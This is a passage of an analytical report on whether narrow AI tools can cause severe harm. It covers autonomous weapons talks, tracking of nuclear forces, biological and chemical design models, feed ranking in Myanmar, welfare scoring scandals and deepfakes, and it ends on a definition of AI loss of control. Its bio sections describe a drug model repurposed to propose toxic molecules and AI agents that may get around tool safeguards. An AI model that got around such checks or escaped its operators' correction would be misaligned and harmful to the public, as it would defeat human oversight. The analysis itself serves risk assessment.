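International rules could limit these weapons whatever software they run, because the proposed rules concern what a weapon does without human control. Governments have discussed the weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. A group of government experts adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. A week-long review conference in Geneva then ended on 21 November without binding rules.

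The member states agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028 but left open whether it will be legally binding. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). Any one of the convention's 128 parties can block a decision.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives a detailed account of the last night of the conference. Løvold works for a group that campaigns for a treaty. At around 2 a.m. the draft still contained a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms, and by 3:30 neither was in the draft. The conference chair called the result a significant achievement. Some observers want the countries that support a treaty to negotiate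 one elsewhere, which would avoid the veto but might leave the main military powers outside the treaty.

Fully autonomous strikes were still uncommon as of 2026. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that even activists who want a ban said armies had used fully autonomous drones only in select instances.

### Tracking mobile nuclear launchers

Far more people could die if narrow tools upset the balance between nuclear powers. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to retaliate after a surprise attack, so governments keep missiles in hardened silos, on trucks and on submarines. A counterforce strike is an attack meant to destroy the other side's nuclear weapons before that side can use them.

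In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that technology was making strikes on nuclear forces easier, because more accurate warheads threaten silos and better sensors threaten weapons that rely on hiding. In North Korea, for example, radar satellites and drones could watch the limited road network available to missile trucks. Much of their argument concerns accuracy and sensors and would hold without AI. But image recognition helps with one bottleneck, which is finding a few trucks in a vast number of pictures.

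Tracking truck-mounted missile launchers is similar to tracking cars. Radar satellites can image the ground through cloud and at night. A vision model marks objects shaped like a launcher, and tracking software links the sightings. The software can also use other clues, such as radio signals or the support vehicles that usually travel with a launcher.

Finding a launcher once is not enough, because it can drive away before a warhead arrives. If the truck can go in any direction, the number of warheads needed to cover everywhere it could have reached is roughly

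(speed × time since the last sighting ÷ distance at which a warhead destroys a truck)².

If a truck moves at 40 kilometres an hour, a missile takes 15 minutes to arrive, and its warhead destroys trucks within 3 kilometres, an attacker whose last picture was already 15 minutes old at launch would need about 44 warheads to cover the area the truck could have reached. If software analysed the picture instantly, the attacker would still need about 11. These figures are illustrative, and the real number would be lower where a truck has to stay on a few roads. Faster image analysis removes only part of the delay. To make up for the flight time, an attacker would have to watch the truck continuously and correct the missile's course in flight.

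The attacker also has to destroy nearly everything. If it had an independent 95 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, it would have about a 60 per cent chance of destroying all 10 launchers in a small force, but only a 0.6 per cent chance of destroying all 100 in a larger one. Better tracking is therefore a more serious threat to a small arsenal such as North Korea's than to Russia's.

Edward Geist of the RAND Corporation argues in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI could help the side that hides as much as the side that searches. A defender can build decoys, broadcast false radio signals or learn which disguises fool an image classifier. If each real launcher had nine identical-looking decoys, the attacker would have to hit ten times as many objects. However, decoys have to work against radar, heat and radio sensors at once, and small states may struggle to afford good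 ones.

### Tracking submarines

Submarines are harder to find because light and radar barely penetrate seawater. Navies mainly listen for them, and machine learning can help separate a submarine's faint sound from the noise of waves, whales and merchant ships. It can also combine weak evidence from many sensors. But if the sound fades into the background before it reaches a microphone, analysis can't recover it.

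Suppose each sensor could hear a quiet submarine up to 5 kilometres away. Covering 10 million square kilometres of ocean, an area about the size of Canada, would take around 127,000 sensors. If each checked for a submarine once a minute and gave a false alarm once in a million checks, the network would produce about 183 false alarms a day. Ships and aircraft would have to investigate these, often far out at sea. Meanwhile, sensors would drift, break down or be captured by an enemy.

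A navy can find a submarine without searching a whole ocean by following it from port or detecting it in a narrow strait. Britain usually has only one nuclear-armed submarine on patrol, so an enemy that tracked that boat would have found the entire force at sea. New sensors could also detect submarines from farther away. A 2020 study from the Australian National University, *Transparent Oceans?*, judged that the oceans were likely to become transparent by the 2050s. That forecast depends on progress in several kinds of sensor as well as in AI, and on submarine designers failing to keep up.

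Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued in *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025) that nuclear deterrence would probably survive advances in AI. They cite physical limits, defenders' countermeasures, and the extraordinary confidence a leader would need before ordering a first strike. An attacker can't rehearse the whole operation against a real enemy, and one surviving submarine could destroy many cities. Their conclusion seems right for the large nuclear powers in 2026. The software for tracking nuclear forces is narrow and much of it exists, but no existing sensors can find every hidden weapon.

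### When a government believes the tracking works

Tracking can be dangerous even if it fails. In 2018 Geist and Andrew Lohn published *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, a RAND study based on workshops with experts on AI and nuclear security. They concluded that AI's effect on nuclear strategy depends at least as much on what adversaries believe it can do as on what it can actually do.

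A government that thinks an enemy can find its launchers may disperse them early in a crisis, let local commanders fire them, or plan to launch as soon as it receives a warning of attack. The enemy will see some of these steps and may take them as preparations for war. Secrecy makes this worse, because a country that has failed to track its rival's submarines has little reason to admit it, and the rival would be unwise to believe it if it did.

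Launching on warning also leaves only minutes to discover a mistake. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. Turchin and Denkenberger cite the case as evidence that quick human intervention has prevented nuclear war. An officer who believed that the enemy's AI had located every Soviet launcher would have had a stronger reason to believe the warning.

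## Can specialised biology and chemistry models help cause mass deaths?

An epidemic can kill as many people as a nuclear strike, and starting one deliberately would take a laboratory rather than missiles. Some researchers fear that AI models trained on biological data could help a group design a pathogen more dangerous than any found in nature. Sceptics reply that designing the pathogen has never been the hardest part of such an attack.

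### What the models predict and design

Developers train specialised biological models on data such as protein or genome sequences instead of ordinary text. A protein is a chain of small molecules whose order largely determines the protein's shape and function. Some models predict the shape from the order. Finding the shape of one protein in a laboratory used to take months or years, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, but Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted more than 200 million. With design models, a researcher specifies a shape or function, and the model proposes chains that might have it. Chemistry models do similar work with smaller molecules, such as predicting how toxic they are.

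Most of these predictions can serve good or bad purposes. During the Covid-19 pandemic, scientists used protein models to predict which virus variants would escape people's immunity and to speed up work on vaccines, as *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recounts. Predictions of which variants escape immunity would also be useful to an attacker.

A chatbot explains things in words to anyone who asks, while a specialised model is usually built for people who know what to enter and how to read the result. Transformer's reporter, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, looked up a half-remembered protein in AlphaFold's database and understood little of the entry. The two also need different safeguards. A chatbot can refuse a request that mentions a weapon, but a request to a protein model may not reveal its purpose. Zakaria (2026) therefore argues in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological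 Tools*, a presentation from the research institute RAND Europe, that safety rules written for chatbots fit these tools badly.

### More attackers or worse attacks

Language models and specialised models could increase the danger in different ways, as Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, argued. A language model makes existing knowledge easier to use, so it may widen the set of people able to cause harm. A specialised model is of little use to a beginner, but it may raise the worst harm that an expert could cause. The two effects change different parts of the same sum:

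expected deaths a year = people able to attack × share who try each year × chance of success × deaths per success.

Suppose 10,000 people are able to attack, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in a given year. That would mean an average of one attempt a century. If language models made 10 million people able to attack, and each had the same chance of trying, there would be an average of ten attempts a year. If specialised models instead made a successful attack ten times as deadly, there would still be one attempt a century. These numbers are invented, and newcomers would probably fail more often than experts.

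Only a tiny share of people with relevant training seems to attempt biological attacks. US universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and medicine every year, yet there have been fewer than a couple of dozen recorded biological attacks in history, according to Transformer. The deadliest in modern US history killed five people in 2001.

Sandbrink worries that AI-aided design could also make biological weapons predictable enough to attract governments. The United States developed such weapons in the 1960s but never put them in its war plans, because they did not keep well and might have harmed its own troops. Iraq never used the ones it made, probably in part because it was unsure they would work.

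In 2023 Sandbrink called this largely speculative, because design tools could then produce only proteins with fairly simple, single functions. The tools have improved a lot since. Zakaria describes an experiment in which researchers used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and some of the viruses worked in the laboratory. They were no threat to people, but designing a whole virus was still only a prediction in 2023.

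### The drug-discovery exercise

The best-known demonstration of misuse comes from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company that uses AI to look for new medicines. Its software normally avoids toxic molecules. After the organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons asked the company to talk about how such software could do harm, its scientists had the software look for toxic molecules instead. It produced 40,000 candidates in under six hours, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. Some were known chemical weapons, and the software predicted that many of the new molecules would be even more toxic.

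Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and colleagues published an account of the exercise in 2022. They had used computers to improve health for decades, but King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) quotes them as saying that the idea of misuse "had never previously struck us". They recommended limiting access to such models, training students in the ethics of their work, and setting up a hotline to report people developing toxic molecules to cause harm.

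The exercise showed that people who knew the software could use a tool meant for medicine to find dangerous molecules with very little work. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report from the OPCW, which oversees the global ban on chemical weapons, presents the exercise as evidence that such models can reduce the expertise needed to identify these molecules.

The experiment did not show that anyone could make a new weapon. King's College London describes all 40,000 molecules as highly toxic, but for the new ones this was only a prediction. The scientists made none of them and stopped before narrowing down the list. The known weapons among the results suggest that the predictions were somewhat accurate, but nobody knows how many of the others were wrong. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons, told Scientific American that in past weapons programmes, what looked possible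 in theory had repeatedly failed in practice.

A new toxic molecule might also add little to what a killer could already use. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo attacked the Tokyo subway with a nerve agent that chemists had known about for decades. The attack killed 14 people, far fewer than it might have, because the cult spread the agent poorly. Chemicals also don't pass from one victim to the next, so killing very large numbers of people takes very large amounts. Most of the worry about mass deaths concerns biology because a virus can multiply after its release.

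### The 2025 index of biological tools

In 2025 RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published an index of the risks from AI tools for biology. They found 1,131 tools by searching the scientific literature, consulting experts and running targeted searches. The tools fell into eight categories, including protein engineering, vaccine design and the automation of experiments. The researchers shortlisted 367 that might be at the frontier of their field, then picked 57 to cover a variety of tasks and designs. They scored each on how much its abilities could help with misuse and how mature and available it was.

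RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that the index rated 13 of the 57 tools Red, meaning high concern, and 15 Amber, meaning they need case-by-case follow-up. The other 29 needed no immediate action. At least eight of the 13 Red tools (over 60 per cent) were open source. Transformer reports that the index showed no link between a tool's openness and its potential for misuse, so the riskier tools were about as easy to get as the others.

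The researchers chose the 57 tools from the most advanced, so these results do not mean that nearly a quarter of all biological tools are dangerous. A Red rating also does not mean that anyone has made something harmful with the tool. The index is a way to choose which tools to test more thoroughly, and Zakaria calls for urgent testing. Outsiders cannot easily check the ratings, because the index does not name the tools. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026), in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, take this to be a deliberate precaution. That seems sensible, since a public list of the most dangerous tools would also help people who want to cause harm.

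Almost as many tools came out in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, which gives a slightly lower total of 1,107. Their developers work in 76 countries, and nobody can recall a tool once it is released as open source. Many tools need only modest computing power. A former US rule set a separate compute threshold for biological models, but GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* says how well compute predicts their danger is an open question.

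Such an index goes out of date within months, so RAND is building a successor that will track new tools continuously. RAND will publish summaries and share the detailed assessments with trusted governments. It will also give developers a calculator to estimate the risk of their own tools and find suitable safeguards.

### From a design to a weapon

A design on a computer can't harm anyone until someone makes it, and it must be tested to find out whether it works. Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* makes this point about all AI-generated biological designs, including harmful ones. The US National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) likewise found that AI design does not replace experiments. It considered three misuses: designing a single molecule such as a toxin, making an existing pathogen more harmful, and designing a virus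 from scratch. The last is by far the hardest, and at the time of the report, no available tool could design a new virus capable of causing an epidemic.

Testing is a particular problem for attackers. Experiments on cells and animals predict only imperfectly how a disease would spread among people, and a trial on people could expose the plot. A state with secret laboratories could do far more testing than a terrorist group, but even a state could not test an epidemic in advance.

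Laboratory skill is another obstacle. Aum Shinrikyo's chief biologist was a trained virologist, and the cult still failed to make a working biological weapon. Sandbrink divides the practical knowledge that textbooks leave out into several kinds, and an AI assistant might help with only some of them. It might pass on tricks that experienced scientists never write down, or combine knowledge from several fields, but it can't give a beginner manual skill.

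The nonprofit Active Site had 153 novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks with the help of either a mid-2025 language model or the internet without AI. Only 5 to 7 per cent of each group completed the three core tasks, with no significant difference between the groups. Participants often named YouTube as their most useful resource. Newer models may well do better, and the result is weak evidence about experts, whom models helped more than novices in company tests for biological risk.

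Materials are a third obstacle. Scientists commonly order synthetic DNA from specialist companies, many of which check the customer and compare the order with a database of dangerous sequences. Sandbrink considers this step one of the best places to stop an attack because it turns a digital design into a physical object. Researchers have found weaknesses in such screening and have since reduced them. But screening can only protect against orders that companies check, and Transformer reported in early 2026 that US law did not require any company to screen orders.

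By the four tests used here, a specialised model does a fixed task, and the experts who use it do the planning. An expert team could therefore use one to make an attack worse without any general-purpose model. But a design model does not supply most of what such a team would lack, namely skill, materials and a way to test the result. No public evidence shows that an existing narrow model has made a mass killing possible for anyone who could not already have attempted it. Narrow tools may increase the harm the worst attacks could do, but it would be too strong to say that they are enough to cause mass deaths.

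### When a general agent runs the tools

A general agent could supply some of the expertise that specialised tools require, and so make them usable by people with less training. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven agents built on language models and found that they could choose biological tools and begin to operate them. The study did not establish that the agents could produce a working design, and the researchers recommend testing that next.

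*Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, argues that using AI agents with biological tools could have both of Sandbrink's effects at once. An agent could help a novice choose a tool and interpret its output, and help an expert combine several tools in ways that would be impractical by hand. Safeguards built into each tool are unlikely to be enough, because an agent may get around them.

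An AI agent may matter more than a better design tool because an attack has many stages. If there are five stages and an attacker has an independent 50 per cent chance of getting through each, the chance of completing all five is about 3 per cent.

| Change | Chance of getting through all five stages |
|---|---|
| No help | 3% |
| A design model raises one stage to 90 per cent | 6% |
| An agent raises every stage to 70 per cent | 17% |
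| The same agent helps, but screening cuts one stage to 5 per cent | 1% |

The figures are only illustrative, and a patient attacker could repeat a failed stage. But they show why modest help at every stage can be more dangerous than excellent help at one stage, and why one strong check can remove most of the added danger.

AI agents still need people or machines to do the physical work. A RAND study cited by OPCW found 15 organisations that run experiments for remote customers in automated laboratories. Fully automated laboratories remain most common in advanced research, but OPCW expects them to spread. It suggests that providers of AI chemistry tools verify users' identities and block dangerous requests. Transformer reports that biological engineering is still too complex to automate from start to finish.

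A general model could therefore increase this harm, mostly by letting more people use existing tools. The threat would still not require general agency as long as people chose the aim and did or arranged the laboratory work. An AI system that planned an attack, ordered the materials and directed a robotic laboratory with little human involvement would be a different case.

### How near is the danger?

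In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin and colleagues (2024) reviewed the evidence on language models and biological tools, found much of it speculative or methodologically weak, and concluded that neither kind of model posed an immediate risk. Both have advanced greatly since then, so the conclusion may not hold for the models of late 2026, but their complaint about missing evidence still applies to much of the debate.

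By contrast, Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that general models can already guide motivated people towards a biological weapon. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) reached a similar view after a February 2025 exercise about a fictional pandemic that attackers had caused with AI's help. Experts who took part found the scenario plausible and wanted action soon. However, people with good guidance would still have to make the weapon, and an exercise can show what worries experts without showing how likely it is.

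People disagree partly because they have different dangers in mind. Harvard's Belfer Center sees lower barriers as the most immediate risk and AI-assisted design of pathogens as the gravest long-term one. Amodei fears that many people would kill on a huge scale if it became easy. Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer worried more about skilled attackers, such as a disgruntled virologist, than about novices. They doubted that even the best virologists could yet build an undetectable, highly contagious and lethal pathogen to order, though David Manheim, one of those interviewed, was unsure how far off that was.

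Manheim also thinks most of what would reduce the risk has nothing to do with AI. Faster vaccine development and better disease tracking would help against natural pathogens and against those from a laboratory, whether or not AI was involved. Mandatory screening of DNA orders would be a cheap addition, and in early 2026 two US senators introduced a bill to require it.

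## Have systems that rank, score or imitate people caused severe harm?

Software that ranks, scores or imitates people has already affected far more people than biological design tools, which have injured no one according to public evidence. Social media companies use software to select what billions of people read, benefit agencies use it to decide whose claims to investigate, and other programs copy a person's voice or face. Versions of all these tools were in use before capable general-purpose models came on the market.

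### How a feed decides what comes first

A ranked feed starts by collecting posts a user could see, mostly from friends, pages and groups. For each post, a model trained on past behaviour predicts how likely the user is to like it, comment on it or share it. The software multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen, and adds up the results:

score = (chance of a like × weight) + (chance of a comment × weight) + (chance of a share × weight).

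Posts with the highest scores appear first. Suppose a like is worth 1 point, a comment 10 and a share 20. A photo of a birthday cake with a 20 per cent chance of a like, a 1 per cent chance of a comment and a 0.1 per cent chance of a share scores 0.32. A rumour about a crime with a 5 per cent chance of a like, a 4 per cent chance of a comment and a 2 per cent chance of a share scores 0.85, so it appears above the photo even though fewer people would like it.

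The formula doesn't account for why people respond. Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) quotes an internal Facebook post from December 2019 in which an employee admitted that a comment expressing hatred of something could help it spread. The employee added that, in recent experiments, removing the predictions of what users would share had reduced misinformation and hate.

### Facebook and the violence against the Rohingya

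In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in the west of the country. The UN Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar (2018) considered an estimate of up to 10,000 deaths conservative. More than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. On 19 November 2026 the International Court of Justice ruled that Myanmar had committed genocide, according to ABC News' *In a landmark judgment, top UN court says Myanmar committed genocide* (2026). The court held that decades of discrimination and hate speech had contributed to the genocide, according to LiveLaw's *Myanmar Committed Genocide Against Rohingyas* (2026). Myanmar's government called the ruling a "great disappointment", according to AFP's *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair* (2026).

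Much of the hate speech was on Facebook, which was effectively the whole internet for most users in Myanmar. People linked to the army and to Buddhist nationalist groups filled it with posts that described the Rohingya as invaders or animals. One post accused a human rights defender of helping the UN investigators, and commenters called for the person's death. The investigators reported the post four times, and each time Facebook replied that it broke no specific rule. In mid-2014 the company had one Burmese-speaking moderator for the country. It reportedly had five by April 2018, or one for every 3.6 million users.

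UN investigators differed in how strongly they described Facebook's role. Marzuki Darusman, the mission's chair, said in March 2018 that social media had played a "determining role", Time reported. In its report that September, the mission called the role "significant" but asked for an independent study of how far posts had led to real violence. Neither statement was a finding about ranking, and Chris Sidoti, a member of the mission, later told Amnesty International that the mission had no information on how Facebook's algorithms worked.

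Amnesty did examine the algorithms, using company documents leaked by the former employee Frances Haugen. It concluded that Meta, Facebook's owner, had "substantially contributed" to the abuses because its software promoted hateful posts. Amnesty also cites a 2020 Wall Street Journal article about an internal presentation from 2016, in which company researchers said that 64 per cent of all joins to extremist groups came from Facebook's own recommendations. The most telling evidence from Myanmar concerns stickers that Facebook gave users after deadly riots in Mandalay in 2014. The stickers had messages such as "Think before you share" and were meant to be put on hateful posts. Activists noticed that they made those posts more visible, because the software counted each sticker as engagement.

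Ranking therefore probably spread hatred of the Rohingya further than it would otherwise have gone. How much further is unknown, because most of the leaked documents Amnesty quotes are about other countries or later years, and nobody has compared ranked and unranked feeds from Myanmar at the time.

Facebook (2018) published an outside assessment and agreed that it had not done enough to stop people using the platform to "foment division and incite offline violence". It hired more Burmese speakers and banned the army's commander. But it has long described itself as a neutral platform that malicious people misused, according to PBS News' *Amnesty report finds Facebook amplified hate ahead of Rohingya massacre in Myanmar* (2022), and Amnesty disputes this. Meta declined to tell Amnesty what it had done before 2017, because it was being sued. Two Rohingya women are still suing Meta in the United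 States, and it has opposed their request for a rehearing by the full appeals court, according to Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*.

### What experiments on feeds have found

The best controlled experiments took place in the United States, where Meta and outside academics changed the feeds of randomly chosen, consenting users for three months before the 2020 election. Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feed with one that showed the newest posts first (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*). These users spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram, and on Facebook they saw less abusive language but more material from untrustworthy sources. Nyhan and colleagues (2023) instead reduced how much users saw from people and pages that shared their politics (*Like-minded sources on Facebook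 are prevalent but not polarizing*).

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi et al., 2025) reports an experiment conducted on X without the platform's help. Volunteers installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds during the 2024 campaign. A language model identified posts that were hostile to the other party or to democratic rules, and the extension moved them up or down.

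| Experiment | Users | Change to the feed | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | 23,391 on Facebook, 21,373 on Instagram | Newest posts first, for three months | No significant change in polarisation |
| Nyhan and colleagues | 23,377 on Facebook | Like-minded sources cut from 54% to 36% of what users saw, for three months | None detected; effects above 0.12 standard deviations ruled out |
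| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 on X | Hostile posts moved down or up, for ten days | Feelings towards the other party about 2.1 points warmer or 2.5 points colder, on a 100-point scale |

The shift on X over ten days was small, but Piccardi and colleagues compare it to about three years of change in American attitudes. Their experiment also targeted hostile posts directly, while a newest-first feed changes many things at once, some for the better and some for the worse. Facebook had also taken emergency steps against misinformation around the 2020 election. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) argued in a letter to *Science* that, because of these steps, the ordinary feed that Guess and colleagues used for comparison contained less misinformation than usual.

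The effects of a ranked feed may also last after it is switched off. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier and colleagues (2026) found that users who moved from a newest-first feed to the ranked one became more conservative on some issues over seven weeks, but users who moved the other way did not shift back. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those activists after the switch.

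### Why small effects in America do not settle what happened in Myanmar

A small change in average attitudes can substantially change the number of people with extreme ones. If willingness to join in violence followed a bell curve among Myanmar's 18 million Facebook users, and only those more than three standard deviations above the average would act, about 24,000 people would do so. If the feed raised everyone's willingness by 0.1 standard deviations, an effect too small for Nyhan and colleagues to rule out, about 34,000 would. These figures are invented, and real attitudes may not follow such a curve.

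The experiments also changed the feeds of individuals but not those of the people around them, so they could not show what happens when a whole country's feed rewards outrage for years and politicians and publishers learn to supply it. Americans had many other sources of news and a company that moderated posts in their language. People in Myanmar often had neither, and their army was spreading hatred.

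A study of Rwanda cited by Amnesty found that during the 1994 genocide, killings were 65 to 77 per cent higher in villages that could receive a radio station broadcasting hate propaganda. This suggests that a medium can make such violence much worse. But radio has no ranking algorithm, so the study also shows that incitement can be deadly without AI. Myanmar's army had also driven out around 200,000 Rohingya in 1978 and some 250,000 in 1991 and 1992, long before Facebook existed.

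The violence of 2017 caused severe harm, and the only AI involved was narrow. Army leaders planned the violence, and soldiers did most of the killing. Ranking probably helped to build public support for the army, but the evidence does not show that the campaign depended on it.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Scoring software can harm people more directly, because an official may act on each result. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a model that learned from past applications for childcare benefit and gave each new one a risk score. Officials checked the highest-scoring applications by hand. According to Amnesty's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), not having Dutch nationality raised the score, and the officials received no explanation for a high score.

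The penalties did more damage than the scores. Under the authority's reading of the law, a parent could lose the whole year's benefit over a small mistake. Someone who had received €12,000 but failed to pay €300 of their own share of the childcare bill could have to repay it all. Families fell into debt, and some lost their homes. The Dutch government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

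In December 2020, a parliamentary inquiry concluded in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice") that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned the next month. The model accounted for only some of the cases, since fraud teams had also treated all the customers of certain childcare agencies as suspects without needing a score.

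The scandal ruined many lives, but it does not meet the definition of severe harm used here, because it affected a small part of the population and the economic loss was modest for a country as rich as the Netherlands.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme harmed about ten times as many people with much simpler software. It compared the earnings people on benefits had reported to the welfare agency with their income in tax records. The agency assessed benefits every two weeks, but the tax records usually gave only a yearly total, so the program divided that total by 26.

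That works only for people with steady earnings. Someone might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and correctly report no income while on benefits for the other half. The program would spread the A$26,000 evenly across the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, so the person would appear to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. They then had to prove otherwise, often with payslips from years before.

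Officials checked about 20,000 such cases a year before automation, and the agency sent out about 20,000 notices a week after it. Between 2015 and 2019 the government unlawfully claimed money from about 433,000 people, whose cases would have taken officials more than 21 years to check at the old rate. The claims came to at least A$1.76 billion, an average of roughly A$4,100 per person, and the government collected A$751 million of it.

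The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission heard from the families of people who had killed themselves after the agency pursued them for debts. It also found that officials had received legal advice against income averaging before the scheme began.

The harm was large because the agency held records on millions of people, could take money from their benefits and tax refunds, and made them disprove its claims. The calculation was division by 26, which is not advanced AI, and many people would not call it AI at all. A more accurate program would have made fewer mistakes, but an official with a calculator and the right payslips would have too.

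Robodebt came closer to severe harm than the Dutch case did. It affected about one in 58 Australians, but the money involved was a small fraction of the national economy, and the government refunded what it had collected. On balance it falls short of severe harm, although a similar scheme that cut off food or medical care in a poorer country might reach that level.

### Cloned voices and fabricated images

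Imitation software gives similar reach to criminals and bullies, who have no official powers. A voice-cloning program turns a short recording, in some cases only a few seconds long, into numbers that describe the speaker's voice, then generates new speech to match. In 2019, before capable chatbots existed, the manager of a British energy company paid €220,000 to fraudsters who had imitated his boss's voice on the phone, according to the company's insurer. In 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants were fakes.

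The FBI's *Internet Crime Report 2025* (2026) counted more than 22,000 complaints involving AI, with losses of about $893 million, or around 4 per cent of the nearly $21 billion in reported losses from internet crime. The AI figure covers more than cloned voices, but it is probably too low, because victims often do not know that a voice was fake and many never report the crime. Even several times that amount would not be a very large loss for the American economy. The fraud could become worse if language models also hold the conversations, but it would then no longer depend on narrow tools alone.

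Fabricated sexual images affect far more people. In 2019 an app called DeepNude could turn an ordinary photograph of a woman into a fake nude, and many similar apps followed. In February 2026 UNICEF estimated from surveys in 11 countries that at least 1.2 million children had been the subject of sexual deepfakes in the previous year. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, found 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 the year before.

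General-purpose products have made the abuse easier. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that the chatbot Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days around the start of 2026, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The Center based its estimate on a sample and counted images of people in underwear or swimwear as well as nude images.

Fabricated images count as severe harm only if "mass injury" includes serious psychological injury. In that case they may well qualify, since the victims in those 11 countries alone number more than a million. The answer would depend on how many of them suffered lasting harm, which the UNICEF figure does not show. This case has the strongest claim to severe harm of any in which the perpetrators were mostly private individuals.

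### Could persuasion tools damage a society's judgement?

A broader worry than fraud against individuals is that persuasion software could leave a whole society worse at telling what is true. Kokotajlo (2020) argued in *Persuasion Tools* that this could happen without general AI and without any AI system having goals of its own. The tools include programs that test which messages work, feeds that select the news, chatbots, and "coaches" that tell a user what to say next in a conversation.

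Propagandists used to wait months to learn whether a campaign had worked, but software can learn from millions of conversations as they happen. Kokotajlo expected people to use such tools on themselves and their own side, to strengthen beliefs they already held. Groups with more money and data would have better tools, so the world might end up with fewer ideologies, each harder to leave. Such a society would be slower to notice its problems and more prone to war and revolution. The harm would accumulate over time rather than come from a single disaster.

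The argument does not depend on the tools being very powerful. If a message spreads 10 per cent better each time people pass it on, after 20 rounds it will have reached almost seven times as many people as it otherwise would have (1.1²⁰ ≈ 6.7). This assumes that rivals do not improve their own messages and audiences do not tire of the first one. Kokotajlo had similar doubts, and thought that progress would probably be gradual and slow, that defences would improve too, and that collective judgement would not decline massively overall. Kokotajlo put the chance that the problem matters more than AI alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, at only 5 per cent.

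A related argument separates weak propaganda aimed at everyone from powerful manipulation aimed at a few important people. Software could become good at both, because human psychology changes slowly and there are plenty of people to learn from. Politicians would probably act quickly against powerful manipulation, since they would be its main targets. Colleagues might also notice if a minister suddenly acted out of character. Propaganda is harder to ban because it looks like ordinary campaigning, and it could help a would-be dictator win support for extreme measures. On this view, addictive AI products are more likely to become a large public health problem than a catastrophe.

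The experiments on feeds fit Kokotajlo's modest expectations better than the more alarming versions of the argument. The chatbots and coaches on the list have become general-purpose models, so the strongest evidence for dangerous persuasion tools is no longer about narrow ones. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training and prompting could make the models considerably more persuasive, but the methods that did so also tended to make them less accurate.

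No study has shown that narrow persuasion tools have done severe damage to a country's collective judgement. Such damage would be hard to trace, because trust in governments and newspapers can fall for many other reasons. A convincing test would involve changing the feeds of whole towns or regions for years and comparing those places with others where the feeds stayed the same. Only the platforms could run it.

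## Which severe harms do need general agency?

People planned nearly all the harms described so far, and software did only part of the work. Some proposed catastrophes have no human planner, or need so few people that almost nobody is left who could refuse to take part. In those cases an AI system would have to plan and act across many kinds of work, which a narrow tool can't do.

### Loss of control

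Loss of control means that an AI system pursues goals its operators did not choose and can no longer correct. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at the safety organisation Apollo Research (2025) compared existing definitions and found that they differ on how capable the system must be and whether people could ever regain control. Some definitions, including one from RAND, refer only to general-purpose AI.

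The researchers separate three degrees of loss of control. A "deviation" does some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can end it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and ends in human extinction.

Narrow software can deviate from what people intended, as trading programs did in May 2010, but a five-second pause in trading was enough to steady the market. A computer worm can copy itself onto machines its author can't reach, but it keeps following the same rules while people work out how to block it. To stay out of control for long, a system has to change its plans when people respond, as the later steps in the table show.

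| Step towards loss of control | Could a narrow program do it? |
|---|---|
| Pursue a goal nobody intended | Yes, because of one badly written rule |
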